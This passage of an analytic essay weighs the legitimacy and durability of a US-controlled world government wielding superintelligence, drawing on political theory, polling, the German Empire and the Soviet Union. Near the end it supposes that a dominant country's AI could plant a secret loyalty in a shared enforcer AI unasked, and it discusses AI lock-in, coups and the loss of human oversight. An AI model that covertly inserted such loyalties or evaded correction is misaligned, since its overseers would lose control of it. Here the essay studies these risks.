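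Whether the government passed the integrity test would depend on what its founding charter promised. If the charter kept the UN's language of sovereign equality while the United States decided everything, the government would continually fail. If the charter openly gave the United States 52% of the votes, as Forethought proposes for an AGI project, the government could pass despite being unequal, because it would not claim to be equal.

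The government would probably do worst on openness to outside challenge. Outsiders could not see the Oversight Committee's logs or the AI's reasoning, and journalists investigating the government might have to rely on AI that it controlled. Public records, foreign auditors and independently controlled AI would help, but a freely negotiated treaty would not necessarily include them.

### Power that nobody else can check

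An objection from republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, applies even if such a government behaves well. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that Philip Pettit defines freedom as nobody having the power to interfere arbitrarily in one's life, whether or not they use it. The usual example is a slave who may do as he likes his whole life, but only because a kind master lets him.

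In the same way, even if the United States never overruled Portugal, Portugal's ministers would have to consider what Washington would tolerate before passing any law. They would learn to flatter and to avoid certain subjects. Pettit's remedy is for the governed to share control equally over those in power. In a world government, this would require something like votes that could defeat the United States and courts it had to obey. Kant had a related rule for citizens, that one person may bind another only by a law that binds both.

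Rost applies the objection to a superintelligent AI that governs within set limits. He tests this arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, correctability, freedom from domination, limits on its scope and resilience, and finds structural failures in four of the six. Better institutions might repair two of these, but Rost sees no such remedy for the other two, because people could not follow the AI's reasons or control something permanently more capable than they were. Checks that normally work separately would also begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI.

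This also matters for the democratic alternative, because a fair vote for every country would give humanity control only if the AI reliably obeyed. The slowdown ending assumes that it does, but leaves open who gives it orders.

### What a defender could answer

Such a government might be legitimate because countries joined it by treaty. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sees an advantage in state consent over global democracy. Equal votes can be unfair to those with more at stake, whereas states that may choose whether to enter an agreement can refuse bad terms. Unequal stakes gave some support to Intelsat's weighted votes, because heavy users of the satellites had more to lose from bad decisions. They give much less support to American control of superintelligence, which would put a Kenyan's life at stake as much as an American's. Consent also means less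 when refusal would be ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak democracies join the WTO voluntarily, and staying out of a world government that controlled superintelligence would do a country far more harm than staying out of the WTO.

A defender could also argue that the government's benefits would make it legitimate. Rost describes a theory of Joseph Raz's in which an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand each decision, but they must be able to judge the authority's record, as patients judge a doctor's. David Estlund replies that knowing best does not give someone the right to rule. Great benefits would give countries a good reason to cooperate with the government, but would not explain why the United States should run it alone.

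Protection from catastrophe is a better argument for legitimacy. If any country could release an engineered plague that nobody could stop, a body that prevented this might be legitimate despite serious faults, under Buchanan and Keohane's exception for cases where the alternatives are grim. But the exception covers only the powers needed for prevention, which may include inspecting laboratories and AI chips worldwide but not setting Brazil's taxes. It also requires the body to be willing to correct its faults, so emergency powers would need an end date or regular renewal by the members.

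Another defence of such a government is that today's order is unequal too. Five countries have vetoes in the Security Council, nine have nuclear weapons, and the United States can already do great harm to most others. Buchanan and Keohane think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states when those states act inside institutions than when they act outside them. This argument is persuasive once the United States has a decisive strategic advantage, because even unequal rules might restrain a country that could otherwise do as it liked. It is much weaker before then, because a country that dislikes American terms today can turn to China, the European Union or its neighbours, and a world government would take that choice away.

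### How much weight Americans would have

The United States has about 345 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 4.2%. Its share of the votes depends entirely on the rule:

| Voting rule | US share of votes | Weight of one American compared with one person elsewhere, on average | Could the US pass a simple-majority decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 4.2% | Equal | No |
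| One state, one vote (193 states) | 0.52% | About an eighth | No |
| A fixed 52% share | 52% | About 25 times | Yes |

If votes were allocated by population, India and China would together hold nearly 35%, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The United States would need allies with another 29% of the votes to do the same. To avoid this imbalance, Clark and Sohn proposed capping each of the largest countries at about 5% of the seats.

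If each state had one vote, people would be represented very unequally. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so each of them would have about 35,000 times the voting weight of an American. The 97 smallest UN members could outvote the other 96, though their combined population is smaller than that of the United States. An American could fairly object to this, but the objection supports representation by population, which would still give the United States only 4.2% of the votes.

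The 25-to-1 ratio in the last row understates the inequality of a 52% share, because the other 7.95 billion people could never outvote the United States on an ordinary decision. Most Americans would not be in charge either. Donald Trump won the 2024 election with the votes of about 77 million people, less than 1% of the world's population. The Oversight Committee in the AI 2027 scenario is a far smaller group.

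Rawls would allow larger contributors some extra voting weight, but that is unlikely to justify giving one country a majority. In the scenario, votes based on AI computing power would give the United States a majority, but having the most chips only shows that a country is able to rule and doesn't give it the right to.

### What people think of a world government

Ghassim and Pauli ran survey experiments between 2017 and 2021 with about 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together have 54% of the world's population. They randomly gave each person one description of a proposed world government. The simplest was "a world government". Others added that it would represent people worldwide through elections or other means, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, or both. In 2021 some versions used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global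 issue. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

| Version | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to issues like the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to issues like the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

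A democratic world government limited to global issues had majority support in every country surveyed except the United States. Support was between 75% and 82% in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary. Russia was among the least supportive countries, at 56%.

Americans clearly dislike a "world government" described without details, but their opinion of a democratic one is less certain. Majorities opposed every version, from 55% against the democratic, limited one to 70% against the one with no details. But 328 of the 1,063 Americans skipped the question. If the rest were spread evenly over four versions, about 184 people judged each, for a margin of error of about seven points. The 55% could therefore easily reflect an even split, but the 70% could not. Ghassim and Pauli also cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "global democracy" or a supranational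 organisation with binding powers.

None of this shows support for the AI 2027 ending, because no version put one country in charge. Support was generally higher in poorer, less free and less powerful countries, and Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in weaker countries may hope for a more equal world order, a reason for support that American control would remove. The Global Governance Forum's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* reports another poll, in which 60% leaned towards a global parliament with seats based on population. The United States would hold about 4% of those seats.

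The questions were also easy to agree with because they did not mention taxes or disarmament, and support might fall if they did. American support might rise if the question specified American control, since part of the objection may be to rule by foreigners.

### Whether the UN's name would help

The public can continue to accept an unequal organisation. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* surveyed a similar number of people in each of 17 countries and found that most did not see global governance as highly undemocratic, even though five countries have vetoes in the Security Council. But those five can block one another, and people who tolerate that arrangement might still object if one of the five made all the decisions.

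The United Nations name would probably help most at the beginning, by giving governments that wanted to give in anyway a respectable way to do it together. More people might see the world government as legitimate for a time, though that belief would be fragile if everyone could see that the United States was in control.

The United Nations name would add to the government's right to rule only if UN members had freely agreed to transfer the name and the new body kept some of what it stands for, such as a real vote for every member. Otherwise the name would describe the government falsely, and the government would have less integrity than an openly American one.

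Formal representation can become useful later even if it carries no power at first. Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own UN seats from 1945, although Moscow directed their votes and other governments knew it. The seats gave their people no independence for 46 years, but when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, both countries kept their seats and began to cast their own votes. A powerless assembly under an American-run UN might give its members a similar starting point if American control ever weakened.

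## Could a federation with one dominant member last?

A powerless assembly would help its members only if American control eventually weakened, and AI 2027 ends too early to show whether it would. Some theories of international politics predict that an unequal world state would break up or that weaker countries would combine against the strongest. According to others, a dominant member can keep its position for a long time if it accepts limits on its power. Most of these theories assume that rulers need human soldiers and officials, who age, die and sometimes refuse orders, but AI could remove that need.

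### Wendt's five stages

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that two pressures push states towards a single authority over organised violence. First, people want others to recognise them as independent persons with rights, and will sometimes die for it. Groups want the same from other groups. Second, states that cannot trust one another develop ever more destructive weapons, so fighting over recognition does more and more damage.

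Part of Wendt's argument about weapons comes from Daniel Deudney. Gunpowder and artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories, but nuclear missiles have made those territories fragile. Deudney concludes only that a worldwide political union is becoming more useful and more probable. Wendt thinks it will come after four unstable stages, whether or not anyone intends it.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
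|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since all are enemies | States conquer one another or wear one another out |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, though limited war is still allowed | War gets costlier, and citizens do not want to die in it |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nothing protects members from a state that turns aggressive |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can withdraw its promise and rearm |
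| World state | Binding, enforceable decisions on the use of force | Wendt expects it to last if it recognises everyone equally |

A conqueror could skip the middle stages, but Wendt doubts that its empire would last. He argues that if the Axis had won the Second World War, its subjects would eventually have broken away or won equal status. In his view, holding down people who want recognition takes a lot of resources, and rulers get little satisfaction from the respect of people they regard as inferior. On this theory, an American-run world government would be temporary, because the United States would have to share control or face revolt.

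The main historical evidence for Wendt's theory is an estimate that the number of independent political communities fell from about 600,000 in 1000 BC to fewer than 200 today. The number has risen since 1945, but Wendt argues that this also supports the theory, because the new states broke away from empires that had denied them recognition. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. The timetable is also loose. In 2003 Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, and in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015) he allowed 100 or 200.

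In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) attacks Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. According to the abstract, Wendt neglects human choice yet relies on it, and talk of inevitability distracts from the conditions that would make a world state possible. The complaint is fair, because at every stage some government has to decide to give something up. Even Hegel, on whom Wendt draws heavily, expected separate states to remain.

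Chinese history only partly supports Wendt. The state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC, and its empire collapsed about fifteen years later. But the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the territory and, though it didn't treat its subjects as equals, ruled for about four centuries with one short interruption. Wendt accepts that unequal governments can survive for long periods, so a country can't use his theory to predict whether American control would last 50 years or 500.

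### When other countries can combine

Balance-of-power theory predicts that such a federation would end sooner. In this theory, states with no government above them fear the strongest one, so they arm themselves and ally against it. In Europe, coalitions thwarted Louis XIV's ambitions and defeated Napoleon, and later Germany in two world wars.

However, a coalition must be strong enough to be worth joining. Suppose the leader has a share s of the world's power, and poor coordination lets the other countries use only a fraction k of theirs. They can match the leader if k(1 − s) ≥ s, or s ≤ k/(1 + k). This means they can match a leader with up to half the world's power if they coordinate perfectly (k = 1), but only up to a third if they lose half their power to poor coordination (k = 1/2).

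The political scientist William Wohlforth used a similar argument in 1999 to explain why no major coalition had formed against the United States after the Cold War. He argued that the American lead was so large that opposing it looked expensive and futile, and that most of the countries strong enough to matter were American allies. China has since narrowed the gap, but a successful intelligence explosion could open a much larger gap. In AI 2027, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, so a coalition of every other country would have less than half as much.

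Computing power is only one kind of power, and weaker countries do not always need to match a stronger one. A few dozen nuclear missiles may be enough to deter an attack. Wendt admits that this is one reason states might prefer a nuclear stand-off to a world government. Deterrence would fail only if the United States could destroy or disable the missiles first, which a decisive strategic advantage might allow.

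Other countries would therefore have to act before the lead became decisive. Once they had joined a world government with its own army, an alliance among them would look like rebellion, and the government could stop it before it formed. Balancing is a serious obstacle to forming an American-run world government, but it would be much less likely to bring down an existing one.

### Power that limits itself

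G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state can win lasting consent by binding itself to rules. The winner of a great war can dominate the losers and its own allies, withdraw, or use its advantage to build institutions. If it builds institutions whose rules limit what it can do, weaker states have less reason to fear it. The winner then has less need to coerce them, and keeps rules that suit it even after its power declines.

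Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945, which worked through NATO, the IMF and other bodies. Its open political system also let allies watch policy being made and lobby to change it. None of its main allies has joined a coalition against it, and NATO has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years.

This bargain depends partly on the leader expecting to decline. American negotiators shared control of Intelsat partly because they expected other countries to catch up. A government with a safe lead in superintelligence might expect to stay ahead forever, and would then have little reason to build goodwill for a time when it is weaker. Its allies would also find it hard to monitor policy made inside a secret AI project. The American withdrawals of 2026 showed that even the post-war limits were looser than they seemed.

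Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that self-restraint is not enough. In his view, people need protection both from violence between states and from a ruler strong enough to stop that violence, and a union provides both only if its members can restrain one another and the centre. His main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the states kept their own militias and the federal army was tiny. No state came close to dominating the others. Virginia, the largest, had 19% of the population in 1790.

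That union still broke down over slavery, so mutual restraint does not guarantee survival. But the early United States at least met Deudney's condition, which an American-run world government would not.

### Prussia and the German Empire

The German Empire of 1871 was a federation with one dominant member. Prussia had about five-eighths of its land and people, according to Balfour's *Second Reich 1871–1918*, and surrounded twelve of the smaller states. Prussia had defeated Austria and most of the southern states in 1866 and annexed several of their northern allies.

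Prussia brought in the southern German states by treaty rather than conquest. *Building a Nation State* recounts that Baden, Württemberg, Bavaria and Hesse agreed in November 1870 to join the existing northern federation. They were fighting France alongside Prussia at the time and had few good alternatives. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, also drafted the letter in which King Ludwig II of Bavaria invited the Prussian king to become emperor. Bismarck secretly paid Ludwig for signing it, largely with money confiscated from the deposed king of Hanover.

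The *Constitution of the German Empire (April 16, 1871)*, in the translation published by German History in Documents and Images, begins by declaring an "everlasting Federation". It gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the Federal Council, which represented the state governments. Thirteen of those 17 had belonged to states that Prussia had annexed. Bavaria had six votes, Saxony and Württemberg four each, Baden and Hesse three each, and the other nineteen states one or two each.

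| Decision in the Federal Council | Rule | Could Prussia pass it alone? | Could Prussia block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Majority of votes cast, with Prussia breaking ties | No | No |
| Change to the army, the navy or certain taxes | Majority, but Prussia could insist on keeping existing arrangements | No | Yes |
| Amendment to the constitution | Failed if 14 votes opposed it | No | Yes |
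| Change to one state's special rights | That state also had to consent | No | Yes |

Prussia held only 29% of the votes, much less than its share of the population, but it needed just twelve more for a tie, which it could break in its own favour. The twelve small states inside its territory had at least one vote each, and they depended on Prussian railways and markets.

The southern states got protection too. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg together had 14 votes, just enough to block any constitutional amendment. Bavaria and Württemberg kept their own postal services, and in peacetime the Bavarian army obeyed the Bavarian king. In 1911 Alsace-Lorraine received three votes, to be controlled by a governor the emperor appointed. The other states insisted that those votes not count if they would give Prussia a majority.

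Prussia could give the other states a generous share of the votes because its power came from other sources. Its king was always the German emperor. He commanded the army and navy, and German troops swore to obey him unconditionally. He also appointed the chancellor, who was nearly always Prussia's prime minister as well and so instructed its 17 delegates. *The Kaiser in the Federal State, 1871–1918* (Haardt, 2016) concludes that the emperor's power under the constitution rested on Prussia. Critics at the time called the result the "Prussianization" of Germany, according to German History in Documents and Images.

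An American-run world government could be set up in the same way. The United States could accept a modest share of the votes, and even give groups of other countries a veto over amendments, if the American president commanded the army and chose the chief executive. Members would need to check who commanded the AI before relying on the voting rules to protect them.

The empire lasted 47 years, and no state tried to leave. Over time, power moved from the state governments to national institutions, including a parliament that all adult men could vote for. A Hanns Seidel Foundation review of Haardt's later book describes the league of princes in the Federal Council as little more than a founding legend.

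The German federation outlasted Prussia, the state that had dominated it. It survived November 1918, when, after defeat in war, sailors mutinied, soldiers joined them, and the emperor and all the other German monarchs fell. The 1919 constitution capped Prussia at two fifths of the votes in the upper house and let the Prussian provinces cast half of Prussia's votes. The Allies abolished Prussia in 1947.

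The German Empire is some evidence that an unequal federation can last and later become fairer. But most of its people already thought of themselves as Germans, and most lived in Prussia, whereas Americans are a small minority of the world's people. Prussian dominance also ended because the empire lost a war to foreign powers and its own forces stopped obeying. A world government would have no foreign powers to defeat it, and if its soldiers were robots, they might never mutiny.

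### The Soviet republics' right to leave

The Soviet Union promised its members more freedom than the German Empire had. From 1924 its constitutions gave each republic the right to secede, but for more than sixty years that right had almost no effect, because the Communist Party ran every republic from Moscow and anyone who seriously proposed leaving risked prison or worse.

When Lithuania declared independence from the Soviet Union in March 1990, Moscow cut off most of its fuel. A new Soviet law then required a two-thirds vote in a referendum and a transition of up to five years before any republic could leave. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Lithuania's capital. The republics were able to leave later that year only because a failed coup in August had wrecked the central government.

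Russia, which had about half the Soviet population, helped to dissolve the Soviet Union. In December 1991 its president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed with the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus that the union no longer existed. A dominant member may therefore leave a union because it is tired of paying for it or because its leaders want to get rid of a rival central government. American voters might one day tire of a world government too, though they would find it harder to give up if they feared that another country would then build a rival superintelligence.

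### Why weaker countries would hesitate to join

A dominant member faces a commitment problem because it cannot easily make a credible promise not to use its power later. The promise may be sincere, but circumstances and leaders change, and nobody can punish the country for breaking it. Weaker countries that foresee this will resist joining, even if both sides would be better off under the proposed terms.

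Suppose joining is permanent and is worth 10 to a country if the United States keeps its promises, but only 2 if it doesn't. Staying out is worth 6. The country should join only if 10q + 2(1 − q) > 6, where q is the chance that the United States keeps its promises, so q must be above 50%. If an American lead later reduces the value of staying out to 3, q only has to be above 12.5%.

These invented figures show why a dominant power might prefer to wait. As its lead grows, other countries will accept weaker promises because refusing would harm them more. They have the most bargaining power early, when they also have the most reason to refuse. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that the same problem can cause wars. A country that expects to be at its rival's mercy later may prefer to fight now, whatever the rival promises.

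The usual remedies work well only when the dominant member is not too dominant.

A right to leave protects a country only if the country can survive outside and the other members will let it go. Few countries could prosper without access to the best AI. An authority created to prevent dangerous AI projects also couldn't let a member leave and start one. The authority might let members withdraw from everything except the ban on such projects, but the United States would probably decide which projects were dangerous.

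Splitting command among several members would stop one leader from using the army or the AI alone, but only if each member kept control of its share. In 1914 Bavaria had only three of Germany's 25 army corps, and they came under the emperor's command when war began. A member's share of a world army would give it just as little control if its machines ran on American software. If members did control their shares, each might be able to block the use of the whole force, as any permanent member of the Security Council could have done with the force planned under Article 43.

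An expiry date forces the members to reconsider an arrangement only if power returns to them on that date. Intelsat's interim treaty stayed in force until the members had agreed on a replacement. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then parliament contained only Nazis and deputies sitting as their guests, and it renewed the act. Hitler eventually extended it by decree.

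The members could instead have a jointly designed AI enforce the terms, as the United States and China do in AI 2027. This is the only one of the four remedies that might bind a country stronger than all the others together, because the AI would control the weapons. But weaker members would have to trust a system they might not be able to inspect. The country with the best AI researchers could build a secret loyalty into it, or that country's own AI could do so without being asked. If the enforcer worked perfectly, nobody could easily correct a mistake in the terms.

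### How AI could make a government last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove the causes of past institutional instability, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that is nearly impossible to change.

An institution would first have to preserve its aims. Written laws are ambiguous, and each generation of judges reads them differently. AI could preserve those aims in much more detail and apply them to cases the founders never imagined. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to give final rulings on what the US Constitution means.

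Digital information can also last far longer than a human tradition. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its aims, checks them every year and repairs any damaged copy from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about one in 100,000 with five copies and less than one in a trillion with fifteen. A design flaw shared by all the copies would defeat this method, so the institution would also need varied hardware and software.

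The institution would then need loyal AI to carry out its aims and enough power to stop anyone from interfering. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution with all of this could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The conclusion concerns what would be technically feasible. It depends on people solving alignment, since an AI that misunderstood its instructions would preserve the misunderstanding. It also assumes that somebody wants to fix the future in this way and has already overcome every serious opponent. A government with all the technology could still choose to hold elections and amend its laws, but a small group that feared losing power would be strongly tempted to use the technology.

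The effects of most political decisions fade, so many people doubt that anything done today could have such lasting effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts that answering this doubt means identifying effects that could easily have been different, would last for much of civilisation's future and would predictably change its value. Control of a world government with locked-in aims would be a strong candidate. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first receives them could keep them indefinitely. The secret bargain in AI 2027 includes an allocation of star systems.

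Lock-in removes most of Wendt's reasons for expecting an unequal world state to fail. Holding people down need not take many resources if AI can detect and stop resistance efficiently. An AI police force would also keep working whether or not anyone respected it. Human rulers might still find domination unsatisfying, as Hegel thought, but dictators have rarely given up power for that reason.

### Bostrom's hopes and Caplan's fears

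In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In the AI 2027 ending, the singleton would be whoever controls the American AI, and the body called the United Nations might be only one of the singleton's instruments.

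Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably emerge eventually and could do a lot of good. It could end arms races, including a wasteful race to seize resources in space, and prevent competition from pushing civilisation in directions nobody wants. It might also stop one state or small group from using a sudden technological lead to exploit everyone else. To do that, it would have to exist before anyone gained such a lead, but the government in AI 2027 forms afterwards.

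The danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. If one country ruins its economy today, its people can move away, copy a neighbour's policies or hope for foreign help. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this risk. He also thinks a singleton with advanced surveillance and mind-control technology might be stable for ever.

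The economist Bryan Caplan starts from that danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He points out that foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China relaxed their rule after Stalin and Mao died and new leaders took over. Comparison with richer and freer countries also weakened the rulers' faith in their own system. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours, and better technology might solve the problem of succession.

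Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one and cut it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. Caplan admits these are guesses, but on Econlib (2008) he still thought the danger was probably greater than most people believe. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy shares the concern, but puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far below 50%, even if a world government forms.

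Bostrom and Caplan agree on much of the mechanism and differ mainly in which danger they stress. Suppose a divided world has a 30% chance of destroying itself, and a single authority would cut this to 5%. If the authority also carried Caplan's 25% risk of lasting totalitarianism, the chance of either disaster would be about 30% with or without it. Someone who thought a divided world was safer than that, or that permanent tyranny was worse than extinction, should side with Caplan and prefer many independent countries to a single authority.

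### A coup in the dominant country

If one country controls a world government, whoever seizes that country also controls the rest of the world. Germany had a smaller version of this problem. Until 1918, Prussia elected the lower house of its parliament with votes weighted by the taxes people paid. In 1908 the Social Democrats won about a quarter of the votes but only seven of the 443 seats. A wealthy minority could therefore protect a Prussian government that the whole empire had to accept.

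In 1933 control of Prussia helped the Nazis take over the rest of Germany. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, and Hermann Göring took charge of Prussia's interior ministry and its police, the largest force in the country. In February Göring added about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly Nazi stormtroopers. By March 9 the Nazis had seized Bavaria, the last big state to hold out, and within a year they had abolished the state parliaments.

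An American president, general or technology executive who secretly gained control of the AI might need much less time and far fewer helpers. The members of AI 2027's Oversight Committee can watch one another, but other countries would have no such protection. Even with honest elections and independent courts at home, they could suddenly come under a dictator none of their citizens had voted for.

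Even a small yearly risk adds up if nobody can reverse the result. Suppose the dominant country has a 0.5% chance of turning authoritarian in any year. If authoritarian governments also have a 5% chance of falling each year, as they might in a world with rival states and mortal leaders, the country has about a 9% chance of being authoritarian after a century. If AI makes such a government permanent, that chance is 39%, and it keeps rising after the first century.

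The founders could try to stop this by programming the AI never to help anyone seize power or cancel an election. That rule seems worth having, but the more of their other political ideas they protected this way, the more of their mistakes they would preserve. In 1787, the framers of the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment of that clause until then, but they had no way to make it permanent.
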